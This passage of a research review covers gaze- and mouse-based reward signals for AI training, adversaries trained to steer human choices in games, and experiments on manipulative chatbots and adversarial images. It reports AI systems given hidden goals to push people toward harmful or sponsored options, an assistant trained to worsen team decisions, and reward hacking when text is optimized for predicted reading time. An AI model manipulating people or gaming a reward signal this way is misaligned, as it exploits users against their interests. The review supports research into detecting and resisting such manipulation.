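|---|---|---|
| First fixation duration | The first pause on the word | 200 ms |
| First-pass reading time | All pauses on the word before the eyes first leave it | 350 ms |
| Go-past time | All pauses before the eyes first move on to later text, including those on earlier words | 650 ms |
| Total reading time | All pauses on the word | 720 ms |
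| Number of fixations | Pauses on the word | 4 |

The first two measures mostly reflect how hard a word is to recognize. Total reading time and regressions also reflect the effort of making sense of the sentence.

Accurate eye trackers are expensive, so some researchers record mouse movements instead. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), de Langis, Walker and colleagues showed pairs of chatbot answers to 300 people. The text was blurred and became readable only under the cursor, so the cursor's path showed roughly what each person read and for how long.

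### Interest and confusion

People look longer at things that interest them, but also at things that confuse them. Readers pause longer and look back more often when a sentence is ungrammatical, according to research that Bondar, Reich and Jäger (2025) review in *AlEYEgnment*. Readers react this way to errors whether or not they like the text.

In *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025), Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues tracked the eyes of 24 people who read pairs of chatbot answers, one answer at a time, and chose between them. On average, readers spent slightly longer on each word of the rejected answers, by 0.20 standard deviations. Word length doesn't explain the difference, because longer words usually take more time to read and the preferred answers had the longer words. The original annotators, not the 24 readers, labeled the answers "preferred" or "rejected", but the result was similar for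 the answers on which the readers were unanimous.

The preferred answers also contained more words, so readers could spend more total time on them despite spending less time per word. For example, 80 words at 0.50 seconds each take 40 seconds, while 60 words at 0.55 seconds each take 33 seconds. A developer would therefore favor the longer answer by rewarding total time, but the shorter one by rewarding time per word.

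In the mouse-tracking experiment, people went back to the answer they eventually chose in 38 percent of cases and to the rejected one in 25 percent. Annotators disagreed more when reading times were long, which de Langis and colleagues interpret as a sign of uncertainty. One annotator, judging answers to a question about flavoring beef patties, lingered on a claim that mayonnaise is used as a weapon but still chose the answer containing it. The pause alone can't show whether the claim amused the annotator, confused them or made no difference to the choice.

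### Where people look before they choose

The timing of a look may be a better clue to preference than its length. Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation*, tracked the gaze of 30 people as each made 60 choices between two AI-generated images. Each choice took 11 seconds on average, and people divided their gaze about evenly between the images until the last second. Their gaze then shifted toward the image they were about to choose, and by the moment of choice they were looking at it about 80 percent of the time.

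People chose the image they looked at last 76 percent of the time, but the image they looked at first predicted their choice no better than chance. For these images, at least, a reward for catching the eye first would have been unrelated to what people preferred.

Even without the last fixation, measures such as viewing time and the number of return looks predicted 68 percent of choices. Papadopoulos and colleagues see this as evidence that signs of a preference build up throughout the decision. But people looked at the chosen image for only 0.17 seconds longer (2.30 seconds compared with 2.13). If their gaze moved steadily from an even split to 80 percent during the final second, that second could account for the whole difference. Gaze may therefore have revealed little until people were nearly ready to press a key.

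People who were unsure also switched their gaze between the images more often, 0.38 times a second compared with 0.31 for people who were highly confident. A developer could use this to give hesitant choices less weight in training. The researchers think it may be premature to train a reward model on gaze alone, because asking people for their choice is nearly as quick and much more accurate. They also warn that companies could secretly infer people's preferences from their gaze and manipulate them.

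Developers can use gaze as evidence about a stated preference, for example by giving hesitant choices less weight. A reward model that uses gaze this way can learn from people's choices whether a long look usually means interest or confusion. A developer could instead train a model to make people look at its output for longer, but this would reward the model for confusing people as well as for interesting them.

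### What a reward for longer reading would favor

Surprisal measures how improbable a word is given the words before it:

surprisal = −log P(word given the preceding words)

With logarithms to base 2, a word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. Psycholinguists have found that reading time rises with surprisal, roughly in a straight line. If a is the time that a completely predictable word takes and b is the extra time per unit of surprisal, then

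reading time = a + b × surprisal

Suppose a developer used total reading time as the reward in policy optimization. The probability P of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its words, so their surprisals add up to −log P. Using natural logarithms, a text of n words then earns a reward of a × n − b × log P. In policy optimization with a penalty of strength β, the ideal new probability of a text is proportional to its old probability times e^(reward/β). If the model being trained also supplies the surprisals, this becomes

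new probability ∝ P^(1 − b/β) × e^(a × n/β)

The second factor favors longer texts, because every extra word multiplies it by e^(a/β). The first factor makes improbable texts more common. For example, suppose the model originally writes three sentences of the same length: "She took the dog for a walk" 60 percent of the time, the same sentence with "terrier" instead of "dog" 30 percent of the time, and with "quadruped" 10 percent of the time.

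| b/β | "dog" | "terrier" | "quadruped" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no reward for reading time) | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 33% | 19% |
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 11% | 22% | 67% |

When b/β is greater than 1, the least likely sentence becomes the most common. A real model chooses from tens of thousands of words, most of which would make no sense in a given place, so its output would turn into nonsense well before b/β reached 1. With a milder reward, the model would favor rare words, difficult phrasing and novelty. Some novelty is valuable, such as news or a good joke, but a false or bizarre statement can be just as surprising.

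This calculation assumes that people read everything. Readers who are free to stop may give up on a difficult text, which would reduce the total reading time and weaken the incentive to make texts difficult.

### Text written to slow readers down

Säuberli, Jepifanova and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Reading Ease with Gaze-Guided Text Generation*, built a system that can deliberately lengthen reading time. They wanted to adjust the difficulty of texts, for example for language learners, and did not try to hold readers' attention. A language model proposed possible continuations of a story, and a second model predicted how long people would take to read them. The system favored continuations with a high value of

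log P + w × predicted reading time

This is the logarithm of the formula for policy optimization, with the weight w in place of 1/β. The method therefore shifts the generated text in much the same direction as training would, but leaves the language model unchanged. A positive w favors slow reading and a negative w favors fast reading.

The second model was trained on the eye movements of 107 people. It explained 35.5 percent of the variation in first-pass reading time, only slightly more than word length and frequency alone (31.4 percent). As the derivation suggests, a higher w produced longer and rarer words. The stories did not get longer, probably because the model scored reading times relative to the average, so adding ordinary words did not raise the score.

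With w at −5, one story began, "Emily had always been the girl who came in second." With w at 5, it began, "Emma's perpetual existence revolved around mediocrity," and soon broke down into one huge string of hyphenated words. This resembles reward hacking, because the predicted reading time was high but the text was unusable.

The researchers tested only milder weights of −2, 0 and 2 on people. Twelve native and twelve non-native English speakers each read two stories at each weight. They took longer to read the stories written with a positive weight and rated them more difficult, especially the non-native speakers, who also found them less natural. Ratings of interest hardly changed. For native speakers, word length and familiarity fully explained the changes in reading time.

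The experiment shows that a system can make people look at a text for longer without making it more interesting. This resembles exploitation, but the readers had agreed to read every page, and they took longer because the words were harder, which they noticed. The result therefore doesn't show that the system can hold the attention of someone who is free to leave. No published experiment seems to have trained a model to hold people's gaze and then asked them for a considered judgment of the result.

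### Reward models with predicted gaze

Most of this research uses gaze as evidence. The best-known example is GazeReward. *Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2024) introduced it and was presented in 2025 at ICLR, a major machine learning conference. GazeReward's reward model receives the text of each answer, along with estimates of how long people would look at each word.

The table shows how often reward models picked the answer people had preferred, both without gaze data and with the best of several methods for adding it. OASST1 and HelpSteer2 are public collections of rated chatbot answers.

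| Underlying model | OASST1 | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 65.9% → 70.2% | 54.7% → 62.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.5% → 71.5% | 53.3% → 62.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 66.3% → 71.0% | 54.1% → 58.7% |

The paper reports relative gains of more than 10 percent, the largest of which, 17 percent, is a rise of about 9 percentage points. Average accuracy was higher with gaze than without it in all 30 combinations of model, dataset and method, which is encouraging, although the test sets were small (416 and 364 pairs). On RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, the version built on Mistral scored 41.2 percent without gaze and 60.5 percent with it. The gain is less impressive because the score without gaze was worse than guessing.

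In these tests, two existing models predicted the gaze data from the text of each answer. The models had been trained on recordings of people reading other material, so their predictions contain no information about how any reader reacted to that answer. The predictions may help by drawing the reward model's attention to features such as unusual words, which it could have learned from the text with more data.

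The recordings of the 24 readers suggest that such predictions miss some of the information in real gaze. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues ran one of the same prediction models on the answers those people had read. The predicted reading times differed less between preferred and rejected answers than the recorded times did (0.12 versus 0.20 standard deviations). For the answers on which readers were unanimous, the predicted difference was not statistically significant.

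A more recent reward model refines the predictions. During a fixation, people take in some of the surrounding text, about 3 or 4 letters to the left and 14 or 15 to the right in languages such as English. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*, therefore spread each word's predicted reading time over its neighbors. The weight given to a neighbor d places away, before rescaling to keep the total unchanged, is

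weight = e^(−d²/(2σ²))

The reward model learns separate values of σ for the left and the right, which in one setting averaged 0.80 and 3.47 respectively. With those values, a neighbor three places to the right of a word gets 69 percent as much weight as the word itself, while one three places to the left gets less than 0.1 percent. This greater weight on words to the right resembles human reading, though the values of σ varied widely between training runs.

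In the most successful comparison, accuracy on OASST1 rose from 68.4 percent for GazeReward without the spreading to 74.7 percent with it. The gains were only about 2 points when the researchers combined gaze with the text in a different way. The baseline's accuracy also varied widely in the settings with the largest gains, with standard deviations of 4 to 5 points across six runs, so a few poor baseline runs may explain part of the improvement.

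### Training language models with gaze

A more accurate reward model doesn't necessarily produce better answers. Galliamov, Titov and Pershin (2025), in *Enhancing RLHF with Human Gaze Modeling*, used gaze-informed rewards to train chatbots. They also tried a second method, which divides an ordinary reward R among the tokens of an answer:

reward for token i = R × e^(t_i) / (sum of e^(t_j) over all tokens)

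Here t is the predicted reading time of a token. If an answer has three tokens with predicted times of 0, 1 and 2, they receive 9, 24 and 67 percent of the reward. If the reward is negative, the token with the longest predicted time receives most of the penalty. The shares always add up to R, so making an answer slower to read can't increase its total reward. Gaze determines only which words get the credit, mainly verbs and nouns.

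Both methods made training 1.5 to 2 times faster in the main experiments. In one experiment, the chatbot reached its final level after 22 steps instead of 41 when the reward was divided according to gaze. The final quality was about the same with and without gaze. A separate reward model scored it, so the results don't show what people would think of the answers.

Bondar and colleagues used real eye movements to teach a model to recognize grammatical sentences. They started with direct preference optimization on 153 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and added a penalty:

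gaze penalty = similarity of the two sentences inside the model × difference in readers' eye movements

The penalty is large when people read two sentences very differently but the model represents them almost identically. It can therefore reflect how serious an error is, whereas an ordinary label only marks which sentence is correct. Adding gaze improved the model's grammatical judgments. An earlier project, *The Pupil Becomes the Master* (Kiegeland et al., 2024), used eye-tracking feedback in the same kind of training to control the sentiment of generated text. Both projects used longer looking as a clue rather than as the goal of training.

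### Mouse traces from ordinary computers

In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded how people read chatbot answers on their own computers. The researchers paid crowd workers to ask questions about topics they had heard of but did not know well. They used webcams to estimate where the workers were looking, and the website logged the mouse position about ten times a second. The dataset, IFLLM, contains 1,336 multi-turn questions from 59 people. In 695 cases, the workers compared two answers side by side.

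The researchers trained one model to predict these choices from the text and others to predict them from behavior and basic features such as length. Reading further into an answer was one sign that a person preferred it. The researchers then used the predictions to train eight small language models with one to four billion parameters. GPT-4.1 mini scored the models' answers from 1 to 10 before and after this training.

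| Basis of the predictions | Accuracy in predicting choices | Gain in score after training | Average answer length after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 55% | 0.12 | 227 |
| Mouse | 63% | 0.35 | 203 |
| Gaze | 61% | 0.11 | 204 |
| Mouse and gaze | 64% | 0.19 | 207 |
| No predictions (workers' actual choices) | – | 0.11 | 209 |

The paper's two headline results come from different versions. Accuracy rose from 55 to 64 percent with mouse and gaze data together, but the gain in score rose from 0.12 to 0.35 with mouse data alone. Adding gaze data cut that gain to 0.19. Chang and colleagues suggest that the training picked up noise in the webcam data. They add that people have to move the mouse to scroll through a long answer, which makes the mouse's position more informative. For short answers, the predictions relied more on gaze.

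The 64 percent figure is probably too high. The researchers used all the data to decide which 50 features to keep, including the choices they later tested the model on. With every feature included, accuracy was 61 percent. The sample was also uneven. Of the 83 workers who originally took part, 27 completed 80 percent of the tasks, so the model may have learned the habits of that smaller group.

Surprisingly, predictions based on mouse movements worked better in training than the choices they were meant to predict. The researchers think the likely reason is that the predictions came with confidence levels, so training could emphasize the clearest cases, while the workers' choices were simply one answer or the other. The result doesn't mean that mouse movements reflect better judgment than people's choices do.

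Length cannot easily explain the improvement. Automated judges often favor longer answers, but training with the mouse data made answers about 11 percent shorter, and training with the text-based predictions barely changed their length. Length may still have influenced the predictions, because a person can read further into a long answer than a short one.

The researchers also ran a small test in which crowd workers compared answers from one of the eight models before and after training with both mouse and gaze data. The workers searched the internet to verify a claim in each answer before rating it, which makes their ratings more considered than an ordinary vote. Of 60 judgments, 37 percent favored the trained version, 15 percent the earlier one, and the rest were ties. Workers rated the trained model's answers as more relevant but slightly less informative, though only the gain in relevance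 was statistically significant.

These ratings are a reason to doubt that the training exploited quick reactions. But they cover only 30 prompts, and workers who rated the same answer often disagreed (the correlation between their overall scores was 0.25). The workers rated answers from the combined version, not from the mouse-only version, which had the highest score. The evaluation did not measure whether people read the new answers for longer or moved the mouse over them more, so it can't show whether training increased the behavior the reward was based on.

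The design also gave the language models little opportunity to exploit the signal. The reward model can score an answer only with a record of someone reading it, so the language models learned only from answers that people had already seen. They could not try new wording and keep whatever scored well. A developer could remove this limit by predicting mouse movements from text, as GazeReward does with gaze. A language model could then find wording that raises the predicted signal before anyone has read it.

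## Models trained to steer choices in laboratory games

Researchers can train a model against simulated people and then test it on real ones. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, did this with three simple computer games. They rewarded a model, which they call an adversary, for pushing players toward particular choices or mistakes. The model learned what works from records of how people had played, without being given any psychological theory.

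### Training on a simulated player

The method has three steps. First, the researchers collect data from people playing an ordinary version of the game and fit a recurrent neural network to the data. This kind of network keeps a running memory of earlier events. After each choice and its outcome, it predicts the player's next choice. As with a reward model, training adjusts the network to give the recorded choices the highest probability it can. The networks that Dezfouli and colleagues used for human players had only 3 to 10 units each.

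In the second step, this network takes the place of a human player. The adversary controls part of the game, such as when rewards appear, and learns by trial and error over hundreds of thousands of training steps, far more than the researchers could have run with people. It earns points when the simulated player does what the researchers want. Because its score covers the whole game, it can give up points early to earn more later.

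Finally, the adversary plays against new people recruited online. In two of the games, the network also tracks each real player's choices, so the adversary can adapt to that person.

| Game | People used to build the simulation | New players | Adversary's goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two squares | 484 | 157 | Make players prefer one square | Players chose it 70% of the time |
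| Withholding a key press | 770 | 139 | Cause as many errors as possible | 11.7 errors per player, compared with 9.5 when the order was random |
| Investing with a partner | 232 | 209 | Earn as much as possible | Earned more than a partner that repaid at random |
| Investing with a partner | 232 | 155 | Equalize the two players' earnings | Smaller gap in earnings than with random repayments |

### Hiding rewards from the player

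In the first game, players chose 100 times between a left and a right square, and sometimes won a cent. Before each choice, the adversary set whether each square would pay. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it could not simply put more rewards on its target square.

The adversary could, however, assign the other square's rewards when the player was unlikely to choose that square. Suppose a player chooses the target 90 percent of the time in half of the trials and 50 percent of the time in the rest, or 70 percent overall. If the adversary assigns all 50 rewards, 25 to each square, during the trials with the 90 percent rate, the player finds on average 22.5 of the target's rewards but only 2.5 of the other square's. The target then seems to give a reward 32 percent of the times it is chosen, and the other square 8 percent.

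Simulated games showed how the adversary created such moments. It often began by placing several rewards in a row on the target. Once the player had settled there, the adversary used up the other square's rewards while the player wasn't choosing that square, and it rewarded the target only occasionally to save rewards for later. If the player began choosing the other square, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often. Some simulated players tended to return to the target after an unrewarded try of the other square, so the adversary placed the other square's rewards on the next trial, when those players were likely to miss them.

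These tactics were specific to people. An adversary trained against Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, got simulated people to choose the target only 58 percent of the time. The adversary trained on human data did slightly worse against Q-learning, at 55 percent. *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, which introduced the game, describes a similar result in simulations. A reward schedule designed for the right model of the player produced a 64 percent preference, compared with 53 percent for one designed for the wrong model.

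### Causing errors and building trust

In the second game, players saw 350 shapes in quick succession. They had to press the space bar for the common shape, which appeared 90 percent of the time, and do nothing for the rare one. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes and received no information about the player's responses. It put more of the rare shapes toward the end, when people in the earlier data had made more mistakes, but spread them out, probably because players could have stayed alert for a short cluster.

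Players made about two more errors on average, a 23 percent increase. The comparison group seems to be the people recruited earlier to build the simulation, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The researchers also excluded anyone who made 32 or more errors, which may have removed some of the people the adversary affected most.

The third game had ten rounds. In each round, the player received 20 units of money and could invest any amount with a partner played by the adversary. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the adversary decided how much of the tripled amount to return.

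The version that maximized its own earnings repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. When a player invested very little early on, this version returned up to 75 percent to encourage larger investments. The version that aimed for fairness also built trust early, but later repaid in proportion to the investment. For example, if a player invests 10 units, the partner receives 30 and can return 10, leaving each with 20.

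### Which game tests an automatic reaction

The key-press game comes closest to isolating a reaction that happens before thought. Pressing the space bar becomes a habit, and players have very little time to stop themselves. The shapes followed one another too quickly for a remote server to keep up, so the adversary had to run in the player's browser. Players' considered judgment is also clear, since they know the rule and would recognize a wrong key press if they had time to think.

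The other two games depend more on learning and reasoning. A player who trusts a partner after several generous repayments is drawing a reasonable conclusion from misleading evidence. In the game with two squares, preferring the target is not clearly a mistake, since someone who always chose it would collect 25 rewards, the same as the average from choosing at random. The remaining game therefore best isolates an automatic reaction, but the adversary's effect there was small, at about two extra errors in 350 trials.

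The stakes were small too. Participants received 40 cents, plus a cent for each reward in the first game and each unit of money in the third. Errors in the key-press game cost them nothing. People might be more careful with their savings, though many everyday choices online have little at stake.

The adversary was also more effective against its simulated player than against people. In the first game, the simulated player chose the target 76 percent of the time, while real players chose it 70 percent of the time. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the two groups of participants may have differed. They also point out that an adversary can push a simulated player into situations that never came up in the original data, where the simulated player's predictions are less reliable. Meta's ad-writing model had a similar problem when it produced repetitive text that scored well.

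A larger limitation is that the researchers trained the adversary to produce choices they had picked. Developers who train a chatbot on hearts or thumbs-up are not trying to make it cause mistakes. The experiments show that behavioral records can contain enough information to steer people, but not that ordinary training leads a model to use it. Dezfouli called the research "theoretical" in a news release from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO (2021). Still, the first game resembles a feed trained to get clicks on a particular item, because in both cases the reward depends on what a person chooses, not on whether the choice was good for them.

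### A simple algorithm with the same effect

Steering people this well does not require a trained model. In an international competition based on the game with two squares, researchers submitted methods of assigning rewards. The most effective was a hand-written algorithm, described in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025). The 262 people who played against it chose the target 69.8 percent of the time, almost exactly as often as players facing the trained adversary.

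The algorithm relied on people's attraction to patterns. At first it rewarded every second choice of the target, then every third, fourth and fifth. If the player tried the other square, the pattern paused until the player returned to the target. Players chose the target faster than the alternative, and the gap was larger among those who preferred the target more strongly. Their speed may reflect less deliberation, but people also tend to respond faster when they repeat a choice.

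Players who followed the pattern earned an average of 24.6 cents in rewards, slightly less than the 28 cents earned by those who divided their choices fairly evenly. The researchers did not assign players to these groups, so other differences between players could explain some of the gap.

The competition's organizers instead reported in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025) that methods based on mathematical models of choice worked best. The two papers may be comparing different entries, because the competition had one track for schedules fixed in advance and another for algorithms that reacted to each choice. The pattern-based algorithm was in the second track and outperformed the other entries in both tracks.

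In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues modeled people's behavior in the first two games and classified 36 percent of them as resistant to steering. These people had been nearly indifferent between the options beforehand. The researchers propose that auditors look for similar shifts in the behavioral logs of online services, which might reveal steering that users have not noticed.

### From simple games to conversations

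Few later experiments have both trained a model to steer people and tested it on them. In *Learning to Lie* (2025), an AI assistant helped teams of people normally for ten rounds, then tried to worsen their decisions for fifteen. It had learned its strategy by reinforcement learning against a model of human behavior. Teams scored significantly below the level projected from the first ten rounds when that model was built from data, but the drop was not statistically significant when it was based on a psychological theory. The study had only 25 teams and compared their scores with this projection, not with a control group that kept a helpful assistant throughout.

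*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) trained a small language model to persuade another language model. The small model became more persuasive, but it was still less persuasive than leading models without this training.

More often, researchers have given a language model a hidden goal in its instructions. These experiments show how easily a conversation can change people's decisions, but not what a model would learn from human reactions. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people discussed imaginary dilemmas with a chatbot. In financial dilemmas, people switched to a harmful option in 61 percent of cases when the chatbot had a hidden goal and 28 percent when it was neutral, according to the paper's results section (the abstract gives 62 and 36 percent). In emotional dilemmas, the figures were 42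 and 13 percent. Giving the chatbot a list of psychological tactics did not lead to more harmful choices. Most people rated the manipulative chatbots as helpful.

A much larger experiment at Google DeepMind also suggests that how often a model uses manipulative tactics is a poor measure of its influence. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) studied 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India. In discussions of public policy, telling the model to use manipulative tactics raised the share of replies containing them from 8.8 to 30.3 percent. With or without this instruction, the model influenced people more than one-sided information cards did on most measures, and the instruction made no significant difference to its effectiveness. A model can therefore be persuasive without obvious appeals to fear or guilt, and some of its influence may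 come from arguments that people would accept on reflection.

### Whether warnings and reflection help

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested a warning with real products. In two experiments, 2,012 people chose an e-book to receive. The researchers had randomly labeled a fifth of the books as sponsored.

| How people chose a book | Chose a sponsored book |
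|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books higher | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% |

The warning and labels made no statistically significant difference. Simply listing sponsored books first also had little effect, so the chatbot's persuasion mattered much more than a book's position on the screen.

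The researchers also offered people a dollar in place of their book, then repeated the offer after revealing which books were sponsored. The second choice is closer to considered judgment because people had more information. At first, about a third kept their book, with no significant difference between the groups. After the sponsorships were revealed, that share fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups whose chatbot had promoted books and by 1.2 points in the search group. Most people who had kept their book still wanted it, so the result is weak evidence of exploitation, although a choice between a book and a dollar can't show whether they would have preferred a different book.

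More specific warnings during a conversation can work better. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people ask for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal. After its third reply, some of them saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. Labels then marked manipulative replies, and people could click to see the tactic and the goal it might serve. People without the warnings moved 15.3 points, on a scale from 0 to 100, toward the belief the chatbot was promoting. Those with the warnings moved 3.3 points, or 78 percent less.

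This is strong evidence that warnings can reduce influence, but not that they help people tell good advice from bad. Every chatbot in the experiment was manipulative, so a general distrust of chatbots would also have produced a smaller shift. People's confidence in their final belief rose by about 11 points whether or not they saw the warnings.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) found that feedback during a conversation made people less likely to follow a manipulative chatbot's recommendations. Adding steps that required people to think had no detectable benefit, although such steps had helped with single decisions in earlier research. The feedback did not make people more likely to report manipulation, so they may have resisted it without consciously recognizing it.

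People trained beforehand have been only slightly less likely to be persuaded by a chatbot. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants learned about language models by playing the part of one in training. A chatbot later persuaded 69 percent of them to donate money, compared with 76 percent of an untrained group. When it asked for a payment, the figures were 26 and 32 percent. Each group had between 34 and 54 people, so differences this small could easily be due to chance.

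These experiments provide little evidence about the effect of time alone. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026), a study of 120 people, reports that the effects of appeals to authority were the strongest and the slowest to fade. A delay before a decision might therefore help less against a chatbot that sounds like an expert. To find out, researchers would need to randomly vary how long people wait without giving them new information.

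Warnings also depend on detecting manipulation. Smith and colleagues took their labels from the chatbot's own plan, which recorded the intended tactic for each reply, so they didn't have to identify tactics from the conversation alone. When they tried to do so, two of the researchers agreed only moderately with each other, and an automated classifier hardly agreed with either of them.

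## Altered images that sway human perception

The adversary in the laboratory games learned how to steer people by training on records of their choices. Researchers can also sway what people report seeing without such records. They alter a photograph until a neural network trained to recognize objects labels it as something else, then test whether the alteration affects people too. These experiments show whether optimization can find features that influence people without their noticing, but not what a model would learn from quick human reactions, because the images are optimized to change the network's output.

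### How to fool an image classifier

An image classifier takes in the color values of a picture and gives a probability for each kind of object it was trained to recognize. An adversarial image is a picture altered to make a classifier mislabel it. For example, a classifier may confidently label an altered photo of a vase "cat", even though the vase looks the same to people.

To make such an image, an algorithm calculates a gradient, which indicates whether raising or lowering each color value would make the target label more probable. It then moves every value a small step in the helpful direction and repeats the process:

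new image = current image + α × sign(gradient of log P(target label))

Here α is the size of the step. The algorithm also limits how far any value can move from the original. This limit is epsilon (ε). Color values run from 0 to 255. If ε is 2, a red value of 120 has to stay between 118 and 122.

Such small changes can work because there are so many of them. A picture 256 pixels wide and 256 high has 196,608 color values. Suppose changing each value raises the natural logarithm of the odds of "cat" by only 0.00005, and these effects add up to about 9.8. That would turn odds of 100 to 1 against a cat into odds of more than 180 to 1 in favor. Random noise of the same strength would have little effect, because the effects of its individual changes would mostly cancel out.

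### Cats and dogs at a glance

Nobody can calculate a gradient through a human brain, so in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) relied on the fact that alterations that fool several networks often fool another network that wasn't used to create them. They altered pictures to fool ten networks at once, with ε set to 32, and gave each network a first layer that blurred the picture roughly as the eye does away from the center of gaze.

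In the experiment, 38 people saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of high-contrast patterns. They then labeled the picture as cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage. For comparison, some pictures had the same alteration flipped upside down, which kept its strength but almost eliminated its effect on networks. People's error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher (95 percent confidence interval) when the alteration was the right way up.

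In another test, neither label was correct. For example, people saw an airplane altered to look like a dog to the networks and had to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the targeted label more than half the time for all three pairs, so the alterations did more than make pictures harder to see. This bias was statistically significant among faster answers but not among slower ones. However, participants set their own pace, and an alteration that worked well may have made answers both quicker and more biased.

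### Why the pictures appeared so briefly

Signals from the eye pass through a series of visual areas in the brain, and later areas also send feedback to earlier ones. The first pass is called the feedforward stage. The networks that Elsayed and colleagues used had only this stage, so the researchers expected people to behave more like the networks if there was little time for feedback.

People can tell whether a scene contains an animal in less than 150 milliseconds, even when another pattern, called a mask, replaces the scene after about 30 milliseconds. *The power of the feed-forward sweep* (VanRullen, 2008) argues that the first pass of signals through the visual system is enough for rough recognition, while awareness of the scene probably requires feedback. Recordings reviewed in *Probing feedforward and feedback contributions to awareness with visual masking* fit this account, since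 masks generally leave the early response in the first visual area of the cortex intact but suppress activity there after about 100 milliseconds.

*Beyond core object recognition* describes two other explanations of masking, in which the mask disrupts the feedforward signal itself or acts through inhibition between neighboring neurons. Newer evidence also counts against the idea that brief viewing makes people see like networks. Klein, Brendel and Wichmann (2026), in *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing*, showed people noisy, blurred or gray pictures for between 8 and 267 milliseconds. If networks resembled the first pass, people and networks should have made the most similar mistakes at some short viewing time. Instead, their agreement never rose above 0.4, the level known from longer viewing, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

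Seeing an image briefly is also different from deciding quickly. Elsayed and colleagues gave participants more than two seconds to answer after the mask disappeared, so they had time to think but very little visual information to use.

### Altered pictures with no time limit

Elsayed and colleagues believed that their pictures would not fool people given more time. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reported the original experiment again and added several without a time limit. In one, 50 people sorted the altered cats and dogs at their own pace and made errors on 13.5 percent of the altered pictures and 8.9 percent of the flipped controls, a gap similar to the one found with brief viewing. But at ε = 32, an alteration can simply hide the details that distinguish a cat from a dog, and the researchers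 concede that this may explain part of the effect.

Three larger experiments used much weaker alterations, with ε between 2 and 16. People saw two versions of the same picture side by side for as long as they liked and chose the one that looked more like a particular object. The table uses cats as an example, but the experiments also covered other objects.

| Experiment | People | Original picture | The two versions | Choices in the predicted direction, above 50% |
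|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 389 | A cat | One altered to seem more like a cat to networks, one less | 3 to 5 points |
| 3 | 396 | Something else, such as an omelet | One altered toward "cat", one with that alteration flipped left to right | 5 to 7 points |
| 4 | 389 | Something else | One altered toward "cat", one toward "truck" | 5 to 7 points |

The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals for all values of ε together. The bias grew with ε but was already detectable at 2.

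Each experiment has a weakness that another makes up for. In Experiment 2, an alteration could make a cat look more like a cat just by sharpening the picture. Experiment 3 rules this out by using the same alteration twice, but people saw more distortion in the version altered toward "cat". A further test indicated that they were not choosing on that basis. In Experiment 4, people sometimes had to pick the more cat-like version and sometimes the more truck-like one. Their answers changed with the question, which would not have happened if they merely preferred the sharper or stranger version.

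The alterations affected people far less than they affected networks. When ε was 2 in Experiment 4, people chose the predicted version 52 percent of the time, while a network not used to make the pictures did so 85.3 percent of the time. People would reach 52 percent if the alteration determined 4 percent of their choices and they guessed on the rest. The equivalent figure for the network is about 71 percent.

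*Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024) reports that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily. They also made few errors when naming the object in a single altered picture, even when ε was 16.

The bias persisted even when people had unlimited time to look. This is weak evidence against haste as the whole explanation, because more time helps only when there is something to work out, as in the bat-and-ball puzzle. Neither version of an omelet picture is really more like a cat, so a person who has to choose has only a faint impression to go on. The experiments also can't show exploitation, because they didn't measure considered judgment. On reflection, most people would probably say that neither picture looks like a cat, but the experiments didn't offer that answer.

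### How closely people and networks agree

*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) argues that agreement between people and networks is weak and depends on the experiment's design. It mainly criticizes *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019), which used strange patterns that a network confidently labeled as familiar objects, such as a bagel. In one version of the earlier experiment, people chose among 48 labels for each of 48 patterns, and about 90 percent of participants agreed with the network more often than chance.

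However, two matches in 48 attempts were enough to count as agreement. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that blindfolded participants would score about 45 percent by this standard. On average, people matched the network on only 10 percent of the patterns, compared with 2 percent expected by chance.

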